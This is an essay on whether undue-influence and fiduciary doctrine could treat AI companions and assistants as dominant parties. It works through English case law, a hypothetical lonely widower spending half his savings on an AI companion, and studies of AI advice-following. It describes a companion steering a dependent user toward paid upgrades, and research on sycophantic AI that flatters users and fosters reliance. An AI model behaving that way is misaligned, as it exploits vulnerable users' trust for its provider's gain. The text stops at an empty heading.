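# AI assistants as the dominant party in a relationship of trust and dependence

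## How the law treats gifts and bargains made under a trusted person's influence

Courts can undo a gift or bargain for undue influence, which means that one person obtained another's consent through pressure or by abusing a relationship of trust or dependence. English judges developed the doctrine in disputes about parents, guardians, solicitors and religious advisers, and courts in the United States and the Commonwealth apply versions of it. Many people now take advice from AI assistants, and some talk daily and affectionately with an AI companion, a system designed or used for a continuing social or emotional relationship. Could a court treat such a system, or the company that provides it, as it would a solicitor or guardian?

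In a hypothetical case, a widower who lives alone talks to an AI companion every evening. After some months he consults it about most things, including his savings and whether to phone his son. It replies warmly and sometimes suggests a more expensive subscription, a virtual gift, or a paid feature that would improve its memory of him. He follows these suggestions, and by the end of a year he has paid the company £11,000, about half his savings. Nobody threatens him, and the screen shows the price each time. His son thinks his father should get the money back.

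### Pressure and abuse of a relationship

The modern English law comes largely from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), usually cited as *Etridge (No 2)*, in which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, heard eight appeals together. In each, a wife had given a bank security over her share of the family home for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that he had unduly influenced her. Five judges gave opinions and all supported Lord Nicholls's, so Lady Simler, in the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), treated his as the most authoritative.

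Lord Nicholls began by observing that people try to influence one another all the time. The common law interfered only with duress, which at first meant little more than physical coercion. Courts of equity, whose rules rested on conscience, went further and examined how a person had come to intend the transaction. He considered influence undue when the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise because people acquire and use influence in too many ways.

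Lord Nicholls separated two kinds of conduct. The first is overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, which lawyers call actual undue influence. The widower has no complaint of that sort. The second arises where one person has gained influence or ascendancy over another and takes unfair advantage of it. This kind may involve no act of persuasion, because the relationship itself disposes one person to agree to what the other proposes. Lord Nicholls's example was *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), in which a father short of money got his children to pledge their future shares of a family settlement for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but he inferred it because the children were still partly under their father's control, none of them knew anything of business, and the father never came to court to explain himself.

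A recent case, *Waller-Edwards*, is closer to the widower's. When Catherine Waller-Edwards began a relationship with a builder in late 2011, she was emotionally vulnerable but financially secure, with a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000 and savings of £150,000. According to the Supreme Court, he persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was still building, which already carried a debt, and the couple later remortgaged it. By the time they separated, her savings were gone and under the mortgage terms she could not live in the house. The trial judge found that she had entered into all of these transactions under the builder's undue influence. Nobody challenged that finding on appeal, which concerned only the bank's position.

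Lawyers often call this second kind presumed undue influence. Lord Nicholls understandably found the label a little confusing. The presumption is a way to prove undue influence, and a claimant who can show by other evidence that someone abused his trust does not need the presumption.

### How the presumption works

A person who alleges undue influence must prove it on the usual civil standard, more likely than not. This is hard when the influence happened in private and left no evidence. The presumption of undue influence helps by letting the court infer undue influence once the claimant has proved two facts.

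A person challenging a gift or bargain must first show a relationship of influence, meaning that he placed trust and confidence in the other party or that the other party gained ascendancy over him. There is no closed list of such relationships. A bank, for example, does not normally hold such influence over a customer, but in exceptional cases it may. Trust is not essential, since the doctrine also covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person. Lord Nicholls reviewed the words judges had used, including reliance, dependence, domination and control, and concluded that each had its place but none covered every case. These words get their meaning mostly from older decisions about particular relationships.

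The claimant must then show that the transaction calls for explanation. The test comes from *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), where Lord Justice Lindley asked whether a gift was too large to be explained by friendship, family ties, charity or other ordinary motives. Lord Nicholls observed that without this requirement, courts would presume wrongdoing behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent and every reasonable fee a client agrees to pay a solicitor. The widower's basic subscription resembles the solicitor's fee. Spending half his savings is harder to explain by ordinary motives, though a defendant would answer that people also spend heavily on hobbies and company.

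The size of a transaction does not alone decide whether it calls for explanation, as the wives' cases show. Judges had for some years asked whether a transaction was to the claimant's "manifest disadvantage", but they struggled to apply the phrase to a wife who guaranteed her husband's overdraft. On a narrow view, she took on a serious liability and received nothing. But if the family lived off the husband's business, she had good reason to support it. The House of Lords dropped the phrase and returned to Lindley's test, under which such a guarantee does not ordinarily call for explanation, however risky, though particular guarantees still might.

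Once the claimant has proved both facts, the court may infer that the other party preferred his own interests and abused his influence, unless he gives a satisfactory explanation. He now has the evidential burden, which means he must produce evidence to counter the inference, such as proof that the giver had settled on the gift years before they met. The worse the transaction was for the vulnerable person, the more convincing the explanation has to be. Lord Nicholls compared the inference to *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule in accident law under which some accidents are themselves evidence of carelessness. The ultimate burden of proof stays with the claimant, who wins only if the whole of the evidence shows that undue influence is more likely than not.

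A different presumption, easily confused with this one, concerns only whether influence existed. For certain relationships, courts presume influence irrebuttably, meaning they will not hear evidence against it. Lord Nicholls listed parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. A client who made a large gift to her solicitor therefore does not need to prove that she trusted him, and he cannot deny that he had influence over her. She must still show that the transaction calls for explanation, and the solicitor may still show that she gave freely.

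In each relationship on this list, one party is vulnerable and dependent, and large gifts from that party are not normally expected. Marriage does not meet the second condition, because it is not unusual for a wife to give her husband a substantial benefit out of affection. AI companions are not on the list, so the widower would currently have to prove from his own history that he trusted or depended on the companion, and then answer the objection that he was trusting a piece of software.

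English judges have not fully agreed on whether the dominant party must have done something wrong. Lord Nicholls took undue influence to imply impropriety, a misuse of influence, so a husband's hopeful exaggeration about his business prospects does not qualify on its own. In *Pesticcio v Huet* (2004), Lord Justice Mummery based the doctrine on public policy. In his view, the court intervenes because influence presumed from a relationship of trust should not work to the weaker party's disadvantage when ordinary motives do not explain the transaction, and no dishonest or wrongful act is necessary. The two approaches would give the same result in most family disputes, but they could well give different results for an AI companion, whose replies might lead a man to overspend without anyone at the company having intended it or even known that he existed.

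### Independent advice and rescission

Defendants often answer the inference by showing that the claimant took independent advice, meaning advice from someone unconnected with the dominant party. Such advice can show that she understood what she was doing but not, by itself, that she acted freely, since a person may understand every consequence of a gift and still make it under another's influence. Lord Nicholls therefore treated it as a question of fact in each case whether the outside advice had an "emancipating effect". The wives' lawyers had told the court that the advice banks arranged for wives was often so perfunctory that it was a charade. It is also hard to say what would count as outside advice for a person whose usual adviser is an AI system.

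A claimant who succeeds is entitled to rescission, which undoes the transaction so that each side returns what it received. Until then the transaction is valid but voidable, which means the influenced party can choose whether to challenge it. She can lose the right to rescind if she affirms the transaction once she is free of the influence, if she waits too long after that point, or if an innocent third party has since acquired the property. The influence need only have played a part in her decision, and she does not have to show that she would have refused without it.

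Services are hard to hand back. The widower, for example, cannot return a year of conversation. Courts therefore aim for a practically just result, usually through an allowance in money. In the 1980s, the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan succeeded in setting aside the agreements he had signed with his management as a young unknown, but the Court of Appeal still allowed the managers reasonable pay for their work. Under that approach, a provider that lost such a case might keep a fair price for the service and refund the rest.

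### Wills

The rules so far cover gifts and bargains between living people. Someone who challenges a will in England gets no presumption of undue influence. In the Court of Appeal's *Rita Rea v Remo Rea & Ors* (2024), Lord Justice Newey restated that undue influence over a will means coercion, and that the challenger has to prove it. Affection, gratitude, pity and persistent persuasion are all legitimate. He quoted a Victorian judge who said that a testator, the person who makes the will, "may be led but not driven". Coercion need not involve force, since a little pressure on someone near death may be enough to make them give in for the sake of quiet. But the challenger has to show that somebody exerted that pressure, not just that they could have.

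The facts illustrate how demanding this is. Anna Rea, who died in 2016 aged 85, had made a will in 1986 that divided her property equally among her four children. Her daughter Rita moved in after Anna's heart attack in 2009 and became her main carer. In 2015 Anna, by then in a wheelchair, made a new will that left Rita the house, her only substantial asset. A solicitor took her instructions, with Rita in the room at Anna's insistence. Anna's doctor assessed her capacity, asked whether anyone was pressing her, and recorded that she said no. The trial judge nevertheless found coercion. He relied on Anna's frailty and dependence, Rita's forceful personality, the timing of the will, the secrecy afterwards and the untruths he thought Rita had told in evidence. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. *Against Your Will* (Feeney, 2026) explains that Anna had a rational basis for leaving the house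 to the child who lived there and cared for her.

Under the test approved by the Court of Appeal, undue influence must be more probable than any other hypothesis, so a challenge to a will fails if another explanation is equally likely. Judges may also start from the view that coercion is inherently unlikely, since people who hope to inherit are more likely to rely on affection. If Anna had given Rita the house while alive, the brothers could have argued that Anna's dependence and the size of the gift together put the burden on Rita to explain it. The rules for lifetime gifts and wills differ even more for professionals. When a client makes a lifetime gift to a solicitor, courts irrebuttably presume that the solicitor had influence over the client, but the solicitor may lawfully use that influence to obtain a legacy if he stops short of coercion. If the widower had left the £11,000 to the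 company in his will, the law would have permitted warm persuasion from the companion.

The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, considers this too hard on challengers. Undue influence tends to happen in private, and the main witness, the testator, is dead by the time anyone complains. The Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) recommends that courts be able to infer undue influence where the evidence gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. The judge would have to consider any relationship of influence between the testator and the suspected person, that person's conduct over the making of the will, and the surrounding circumstances. Anyone seeking to uphold the will would then have to satisfy the court that it reflected the testator's own freely formed intentions. The proposal is not yet law, and according to Hansard's *Modernising Wills*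 (2026), the minister Sarah Sackman told the House of Commons on 30 June 2026 that the government was taking its time to consider the report and would respond in due course. Many US states already allow a presumption of undue influence over wills, typically where a person in a confidential relationship with the testator benefits and the circumstances are suspicious.

### Fiduciary duty

The widower's son might instead say that the company should have been looking after his father all along, which is an allegation of breach of fiduciary duty. A fiduciary is a person legally bound to act in another's interest in some matter, such as a trustee, company director or solicitor. In *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), the UK Supreme Court identified the distinguishing obligation as single-minded loyalty to the person served, whom lawyers call the principal. Without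 the principal's fully informed consent, a fiduciary therefore may not profit from the position or enter a situation in which personal interest conflicts with the duty.

The rule on profits a fiduciary makes from the role is strict. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), Lord Briggs explained that such profits belong in equity to the principal from the moment the fiduciary receives them. Even if the principal knew about the profits, the fiduciary must pay them over unless the principal gave fully informed consent to the fiduciary's keeping them.

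Fiduciary duty governs how a person must behave throughout the relationship, whereas undue influence is a reason to undo a particular transaction because one party did not consent freely. A fiduciary can breach this duty through a deal that the principal freely chose and benefited from, and a parent or lover can exert undue influence without ever having been the other person's trustee or agent. Both doctrines can apply in relationships such as that of solicitor and client, where the solicitor owes the client loyalty and the courts also presume that the solicitor has influence over the client.

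They also differ in what triggers them, and *Hopcraft* matters a good deal here for any claim against a company. The claimants had bought cars on credit through dealers who took commission from the lenders and disclosed it partly or not at all. The Supreme Court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries. A fiduciary duty arises when someone undertakes, expressly or by conduct that a court judges objectively, to act for another with loyalty, and these dealers were plainly pursuing a profitable sale throughout. The customers' trust in them did not alter that. *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)* (Clover Alcolea, 2025) sets out the judges' reasoning that the vulnerability and trust typical of a fiduciary relationship result from the undertaking and do not create it. A customer may trust a plumber to do a good job, or take a wine waiter's advice, without making either a fiduciary.

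Dependence is therefore close to central in an undue influence claim, but it is far from enough to establish a fiduciary one. Even if the widower proved that he relied on the companion for everything, he would still have to show that the company had in some way undertaken to put his interests before its own.

A customer who has no claim in equity may still have one under statute. One of the car buyers, Marcus Johnson, recovered the commission under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which lets courts reopen credit agreements where the relationship between lender and borrower is unfair. The Supreme Court in *Hopcraft* gave weight to the size of the commission, 55% of the total he was charged for credit, and to documents that gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing from a panel of lenders to suit Johnson's needs.

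## What the courts have counted as dominance over another person

The widower has to prove a relationship of influence before he can use the presumption. There is no closed list of such relationships, so judges look at how the two people dealt with each other and compare that with earlier cases. Several of those cases involve a lonely, ill or devout person and one particular confidant.

### A medium, a paid companion and a religious superior

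Jane Lyon was a widow with a fortune of nearly £150,000. In October 1866 she visited Daniel Home, a well-known spiritualist medium, in London. *Spirit-Rapping Extraordinary* (Southland Times, 1868) summarises her case. She said that as Home went through the alphabet, raps from a table picked out letters that spelled a message of love from her dead husband, and that at a later sitting her husband announced that Home was to be her son. A week after her first visit she transferred £24,000 of stock to Home. By the following February she had made a will in his favour, transferred almost £9,000 more, and settled a further £30,000 on him, keeping only the interest for her lifetime. Home's solicitor drew up deeds in which she declared that she was acting freely and without Home's influence, and she had no solicitor of her own.

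Home answered that he had no control over the spirits and that Mrs Lyon was vigorous in body and mind. He seems to have been right about Mrs Lyon. The Spectator's *Spiritual Powers* (1868), written before the judgment, described her as remarkably business-like and clear-headed under cross-examination. Vice-Chancellor Giffard nevertheless ordered Home to give back £60,000, as the Grey River Argus reported that August. A barrister in a later case said the court in *Lyon v Home* had found that a confidential relationship existed and that Home had procured it by fraud. Mrs Lyon could manage her own affairs, but she believed that her husband was speaking to her and that she could hear him only through Home. The court ordered repayment despite her signed declarations of free will, which is relevant to companies whose terms of service state that users make their own decisions.

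The dominant party in *Morley v Loughnan* (1893) began as an employee. Henry Morley had epilepsy and poor general health. In 1881 his rich father hired William Loughnan, a former curate with no money of his own, as Henry's travelling companion, at £100 for three months and later £400 a year. Loughnan belonged to a branch of the Protestant Plymouth Brethren whose members kept apart from general society, and he converted Henry to it. In 1883 Henry invited himself to stay with the Loughnans, and he lived with them until his death in 1891, toward the end in a secluded house in Cornwall. Henry did not attend either parent's funeral. Over those years Loughnan received about £140,000 from him, and Henry's executors sued to recover it.

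Nobody disputed that Henry had the mental capacity to make gifts and knew he was making them. Mr Justice Wright looked instead at how the two men lived. Loughnan regulated Henry's food and medicine, drafted some of his letters, and broke off his attachment to a young woman. An elderly friend testified that Henry had promised not to give away more than a few shillings without consulting him. Henry's devotion weakened when Loughnan was away and revived when he came back, which the judge took as a strong sign of ascendancy. He concluded that Loughnan "took possession, so to speak, of the whole life of the deceased" and ordered repayment.

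Wright found actual undue influence, so he did not need the presumption, but he had no doubt that it would have applied. A commentary in the Journal of Mental Science, *Morley v. Loughnan* (1893), called this a distinct advance on earlier decisions because it extended the presumption to a companion of this kind. The executors were suing over the gifts, and nobody objected to the salary. The case is relevant to AI companions because it shows that a relationship can start as an ordinary paid service and later become one of influence.

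Unlike Home and Loughnan, Miss Skinner, the defendant in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), did not enrich herself. She was the lady superior of the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London, which Miss Allcard joined under vows of poverty and obedience. Miss Allcard gave her large sums of money and railway stock, most of which the sisterhood spent on charitable work. Miss Allcard left in 1879 and sued in 1885 to recover gifts that Allen (2022) values at £10,171, though her appeal concerned only two gifts of stock made in 1874. The trial judge thought she had been a free agent, and The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed she was an unusually intelligent woman who knew exactly what she had done.

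The Court of Appeal accepted that Miss Skinner had behaved properly and kept nothing for herself, but it held that the presumption of undue influence applied. Pauline Ridge, in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence* (2003), traces this to the sisterhood's rules. One rule told members to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God, and another forbade them to seek outside advice without her consent. The defence could not rebut the presumption because Miss Allcard had received no independent advice, even though the trial judge believed she would have rejected it as a temptation. Miss Allcard still lost, because two of the three appeal judges held that she had waited too long to bring her claim. Both would otherwise have let her recover at least part of her property, and the third would have allowed part of her claim despite the delay.

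Allen quotes Lord Justice Bowen as saying that people in the grip of religious feeling are perfectly free to give their property away, and "not the less free because they are enthusiasts". But a recipient who holds a dominant religious influence over the giver may not benefit from a gift made under it unless the giver had a full opportunity to take outside advice.

### An adviser and two banks

Loughnan controlled even Henry Morley's meals, but influence over a single subject can be enough. In *Tate v Williamson* (1866) the defendant became financial adviser to an Oxford undergraduate, then bought the student's estate for half its value. The young man drank heavily and died at 24, and his executors had the sale set aside because the buyer had been his financial adviser. Lord Chelmsford said that someone who gains influence because another person necessarily places confidence in them may not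 use it to obtain an advantage at that person's expense, even if the same bargain would have been unobjectionable between strangers. Lord Denning quoted this statement a century later.

Banks are harder to classify, because they routinely explain things to customers while pursuing their own interests. In the Court of Appeal's *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974), Herbert Bundy was an elderly farmer whose son ran a failing plant-hire company. Mr Bundy had already charged his farmhouse to the bank for £7,500 to support the company. When he last did so, the bank's representative left the papers with him overnight, and his solicitor told him he could afford to risk £5,000 at most. Seven months later a new assistant manager, Mr Head, came to the house with the son, bringing forms already filled in. Mr Bundy asked what was wrong with the company, and Mr Head gave his opinion. Mr Bundy signed immediately,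 raising the total charge to £11,000 on a house worth about £10,000, his only asset.

All three judges set the December transaction aside. Sir Eric Sachs, who gave the leading judgment, relied heavily on Mr Head's own evidence that Mr Bundy "relied on me implicitly to advise him about the transaction". He said that in earlier cases courts had often found that one person relied on another's guidance, and that the other person knew this and stood to gain from the transaction or had some interest in its going ahead. He added a further quality, which he called confidentiality and thought impossible to define. He meant the kind of trust a person places in someone who looks after his affairs, which goes beyond ordinary faith in an honest trader.

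Sachs also corrected the trial judge, who had asked whether the bank could work Mr Bundy like a puppet. The presumption does not require that much control, or bad intentions. Mr Head was honest but failed to see that the bank's interests conflicted with Mr Bundy's.

In the superficially similar case of *National Westminster Bank Plc v Morgan* (1985), Mr and Mrs Morgan were about to lose their home because a building society had obtained a possession order. The bank agreed to lend £14,500 for about five weeks to pay off the society, secured by a mortgage on the house. Its manager visited to get Mrs Morgan's signature. According to E-Law Resources' *Natwest Bank v Morgan*, he stayed for 20 minutes and spent five alone with her. Mrs Morgan later said he had unduly influenced her. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision in favour of the bank.

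Lord Scarman upheld the trial judge's finding that the relationship had never gone beyond the normal business of banker and customer. LawTeacher's *National Westminster Bank v Morgan* adds that explaining a proposed transaction is part of that business, and that this one did not disadvantage Mrs Morgan. The transaction saved her home, at least for a time. Some months earlier she had taken legal advice at the bank's suggestion and, on that advice, limited an earlier charge to £6,000. She seems to have been a worried borrower who could still bargain with the bank.

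Sachs had already described where the line falls. A bank does not cross it by explaining the legal effect of a guarantee and the sums involved, but may do so by advising on whether the transaction is wise, in which case the court must examine the whole history between the parties. Lord Denning would have gone further in *Bundy* and given relief for "inequality of bargaining power" whenever a much stronger party drove a grossly unfair bargain. The other two judges did not adopt this, as Lord Scarman pointed out in *Morgan*. An AI provider is therefore not a dominant party just because it is very large and its customer is one person.

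### Which features matter

These cases suggest five possible tests of dominance: whether the weaker person deferred to the other's judgment, depended on the other emotionally, was isolated, got information mainly through the other, or had the other's undertaking to advise them. No single case establishes that all five are required.

Deference is the factor most likely to be essential, since all the successful claimants, and Miss Allcard too, had largely stopped judging the matter for themselves. Mr Bundy said that he "simply sat back and did what they said". Mrs Lyon obeyed what she took to be her husband's wishes, and Miss Allcard had vowed obedience, but Mrs Morgan did nothing comparable.

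Emotional dependence is not essential to dominance. It was powerful in *Lyon v Home* and *Morley v Loughnan*, but Mr Bundy had no such attachment to his bank. His devotion to his son made him more likely to sign, but the bank's influence rested on his trust in its advice. Isolation is not essential either. Mr Bundy had a solicitor in the same village who had advised him on the previous charge, and Mrs Lyon went to the Bank of England herself to transfer the stock. Isolation matters mostly as evidence, because a person who hears from nobody else has less chance to recover an independent view. The dominant party will also struggle to show that anyone else gave advice.

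The dominant party can control information in several ways. Home was the only interpreter of the messages, while Mr Head merely knew more than Mr Bundy about the company's accounts. Sometimes the dominant party is at fault for leaving a mistake uncorrected. Ridge describes *Hartigan v International Society for Krishna Consciousness* (2002), in which an Australian woman gave the Hare Krishna movement her farm, her only substantial asset, partly because she believed that its scriptures encouraged such gifts. In the judge's reading, the scriptures did not call for such a gift from a mother of young children. She had come to trust two of the movement's representatives during the negotiations, and the judge held that they should have corrected her and arranged independent advice. He set the gift aside although nobody had tried to deceive her.

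An undertaking to advise was central to *Tate v Williamson* and helps to explain *Bundy*, but Home had promised no financial advice. A provider's statement that its product does not give advice might therefore help it against a fiduciary claim, which depends on an undertaking, but help much less against a claim of undue influence.

Lord Nicholls said in the House of Lords in *Etridge* that there is "no single touchstone". The doctrine also protects vulnerable people from exploitation, so even deference cannot be a requirement in every case. It is better to treat the five features as kinds of evidence, any of which can make up for weakness in another. A claimant with no evidence of deference would still need to show that the other side exploited a serious vulnerability.

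### Expertise, persuasion and affection

Much ordinary influence looks like dominance from the outside. An expert's client may follow every recommendation because the expert is usually right, and under *Morgan*, knowing more than the customer and explaining a document to her does not create a relationship of influence. Dominance depends on whether the client still weighs the expert's advice. A man who asks an accountant for advice, compares it with his brother's opinion and sometimes ignores both is not under the accountant's influence in the relevant sense, however good the accountant is.

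Dominance differs from persuasiveness because it depends on the relationship as well as on what someone says. The weaker party would accept from the dominant party a proposal that he would question from anyone else. A salesman may talk a stranger into a foolish purchase, but unless he lies or threatens, the law generally holds the buyer to the bargain. Dominance does not always take long to develop. Mrs Hartigan's trust grew during negotiations over the gift itself, and Mrs Lyon made her first large transfer after a week.

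Affection is harder to distinguish from dominance, because people who love each other also defer to each other and give each other money. Loughnan's lawyer argued that Henry Morley's gifts came from legitimate affection, and Henry wrote of his friend's love and kindness shortly before he died. The argument failed because there was so much evidence of control. In *Quek v Beggs* (1990), another Australian case that Ridge recounts, the affection seems to have been real on both sides. Mrs Quek was terminally ill, estranged from her children, and almost wholly reliant on her Baptist pastor and his wife for support. She gave the pastor most of her property. On a generous reading, he was naive and sincerely shared her belief that God had asked her to make the gifts. The court still set them aside because he had not rebutted the presumption. Affection can therefore accompany dominance but does not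 establish it, and a court would look for reliance as well.

### Three kinds of AI use

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant what interest rate her bank pays on a savings account, and moves some money when she sees the answer. She has accepted a fact from a source she thinks reliable. She has no attachment to the assistant, and she can ask anyone else or check the rate the bank publishes. The provider has at most undertaken to answer a question. This is close to the manager's visit in *Morgan*. If the figure is wrong, her complaint is about accuracy. None of the five kinds of evidence points to a relationship of influence.

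Now suppose that she has consulted the same assistant most days for eight months about her debts, her job and her marriage, and that it remembers what she told it. She asks whether to buy an expensive financial planning service from the assistant's provider, the assistant recommends it, and she buys it. This is much closer to *Bundy*. Sachs observed that staff at country branches could become trusted counsellors through a combination of status, goodwill and intimate knowledge of a customer's affairs. After eight months, the assistant has at least the intimate knowledge. It also advised her to buy the service, rather than just explaining it, and its provider stands to profit.

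Her case is still incomplete. She might depend on the assistant very little emotionally and see her friends every week, but that would not defeat her claim, since Mr Bundy was not isolated either. Whether she depends on it for information is harder to decide. She can search elsewhere, but if she has stopped doing so, the assistant's account of her finances may be the only one she considers. If the provider has disclaimed any undertaking to advise, the court would compare the disclaimer with what the assistant did. Above all, she has to show that she deferred to the assistant. If she often rejected its suggestions and chose the service after comparing three others, she had a useful adviser and kept her own judgment. Sachs also gave weight to the bank's awareness that Mr Bundy relied on it, and he counted the knowledge of the bank as a whole, including what earlier staff had learned. Cases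 about bank managers have not raised the question of whether stored conversations that no employee has read count as a company's knowledge.

The evidence of dominance is different for a romantic companion. Emotional dependence may be intense, and the user can reach the companion he loves only through the provider, as Mrs Lyon could reach her husband only through Home. The provider sets the price and can change or withdraw the companion. It also controls what the user hears about the companion. The widower, for example, can look up almost anything else, but he has no independent way to check whether a paid feature will really improve the companion's memory of him. The provider is unlikely to have undertaken to advise the user if it sells the product as companionship or entertainment.

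The widower could be isolated even if the companion never discouraged him from seeing other people. Henry Morley moved in with the Loughnans at his own suggestion, and the judge still treated his seclusion as important. Love for a companion would not by itself show deference, since a user may adore it and still laugh at its opinions about money. The widower's case is stronger because he asks the companion about his savings and does what it suggests. His uncertainty about whether to phone his son would also matter, particularly if the companion's answers had led him to call less often.

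### What would have to be true of real users

The more telling evidence of dominance would be whether users follow an AI system's advice against their own first view or their interests, and whether they keep following it after someone they know objects. Time spent talking to the system, or a high score for trust on a questionnaire, would not establish dominance. The evidence would also have to cover the kind of decision in dispute, because someone who relies on a system for recipes may not rely on it for a mortgage. On dependence and isolation, a court would want to know whether the user had withdrawn from other people because of the system or had turned to it because he was already alone, though either history might leave him vulnerable.

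*Morley v Loughnan* suggests a further test based on what happens when the influence is absent. If a service fails for a week or the provider replaces a model, we can see whether users go back to making their own decisions and whether they regret the earlier ones. A noticeable change in a person's choices while the system is away is better evidence of ascendancy than a feeling of loss in someone who decides much as before, which shows attachment.

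These general findings could support an argument that courts should treat some class of AI relationships as they treat the relationship between solicitor and client. They could not prove an individual claim, so the widower would need evidence of his own history. He might have more of it than most claimants, because his conversations were in writing and the company may have kept them. Loughnan's accounts reached the court with pages missing and counterfoils torn from the cheque-books, so Mr Justice Wright drew the most unfavourable inferences against him.

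## How far people trust, follow and depend on AI systems

A judge would have better reason to group AI systems with solicitors and doctors if many users relied on the systems' judgement instead of their own. Several large trials since 2025 bear on this. People readily trust AI advice and often say they acted on it, and a minority become attached to AI systems in ways that look unhealthy. It is much less clear whether people can resist advice that serves somebody else, because the experiments have mostly used imaginary purchases or a few extra minutes of chat.

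### How many people turn to AI for advice or company

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, though 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of these users, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and 5% a product designed for companionship. A law that covered only products sold as companions would therefore miss most people who use AI in these ways.

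The habit is more common among young people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the American charity Common Sense Media that 52% of US teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. This figure cannot be compared directly with the British one, because the surveys asked different age groups different questions.

People also ask AI about money. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following the advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend. The AI systems he tested gave weaker advice on adjusting spending after a change in income. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies with 210 participants in which experts ranked AI advice on personal problems above the most popular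 Reddit replies, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth.

Some reliance on AI is therefore sensible, and a high rate of advice-following would not by itself show dominance.

### Trust and agreement

People can trust an adviser a great deal and still do what they had already planned. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and a control group decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

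Participants rated the AI nearly one standard deviation higher than the human advisers on rationality, trustworthiness and how convincing it was. Yet average donations were £25.80 after a conversation with the AI, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 with no advice. Differences of this size could easily have arisen by chance. The amount people intended to give beforehand strongly predicted the amount they gave.

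This null result, from a trial with real money, shows that greater trust need not change a decision. But neither kind of adviser was pushing for anything, so the trial did not test how people respond to an AI system set up to steer them. When the advisers named a sum, both kinds suggested about £36 on average. ChatGPT had adapted to the people it was talking to, since it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 trials when the researchers asked it directly. The statistical support for concluding that AI advice made no difference compared with no advice was also weak.

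The AI may have appealed to people partly because it agreed with them. Maier and colleagues found that it affirmed participants' plans in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. Participants who found an adviser more agreeable, whether human or AI, also tended to find it less manipulative. Users' belief that they haven't been manipulated is therefore poor evidence that they haven't, just as Mrs Lyon's signed declarations of free will were poor evidence that Daniel Home hadn't manipulated her.

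Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on its effects, with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's conduct as justified and another to treat it as unjustified. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who talked to the other version, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the approving version more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

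These findings support a narrower claim than the paper's title. "Dependence" means a stated intention to use the model again, which is much weaker than needing it. Both versions also took a side, so the one-point gap combines the effects of approval and disapproval. The experiment cannot show how far either moved people compared with no conversation.

Sycophancy is in one respect the opposite of dominance, because it makes the user more confident in his own opinion, whereas Mr Bundy took the bank's opinion in place of his own. But it could also make dominance easier, since someone who has heard months of agreement may be less guarded when the system recommends a purchase that benefits its provider. Neither experiment lasted long enough to test this, and the AI conversations about the lottery took four minutes on average.

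### Acting on advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of advice-following, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Most of the representative sample of 2,302 UK residents spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed its advice.

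In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about a hobby. The personal topic therefore apparently accounts for about 16 percentage points of the advice-taking among people who discussed one, and a general willingness to try things accounts for much of the rest. The trial had no group that took advice from a human, so it cannot show whether people would have followed a friend or a doctor as often. The figures are also self-reported, and some participants may have wanted to please the researchers.

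People were not much more cautious about high-stakes advice. More than 60% reported following advice that an automated grader had rated as high-stakes, and so did 62% of those with the most severe problems. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign that users don't adjust their reliance to the risk. That may be right, but people with serious problems also have more reason to act, and almost all the advice was harmless. The researchers judged that only 0.09% of the model's messages might have been harmful, and a filter blocked all of these before participants saw them.

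Two other findings help to show whether people were persuaded by the advice or merely submitted to it. People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to do so, which suggests that many had considered it and agreed. People also followed surprising advice more often than unsurprising advice, so the model was probably not just telling them to do what they would have done anyway. Both findings are correlations, and neither shows what users do when they think the advice is wrong.

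The trial found no sign of lasting benefit or harm from the advice. People who talked about a personal problem felt slightly worse afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, but the two groups were level by the follow-up. About 6–8% of people in each group showed a meaningful worsening in symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between the groups.

Conversations with AI may also weaken people's commitment to plans they already have. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. The trial ran once with students and again with a national online sample, and the people who had talked to the AI ended it less committed to their career plans. It is hard to call this effect harmful, because good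 advice may be supposed to make people doubt a poor plan.

### Advice that serves somebody else

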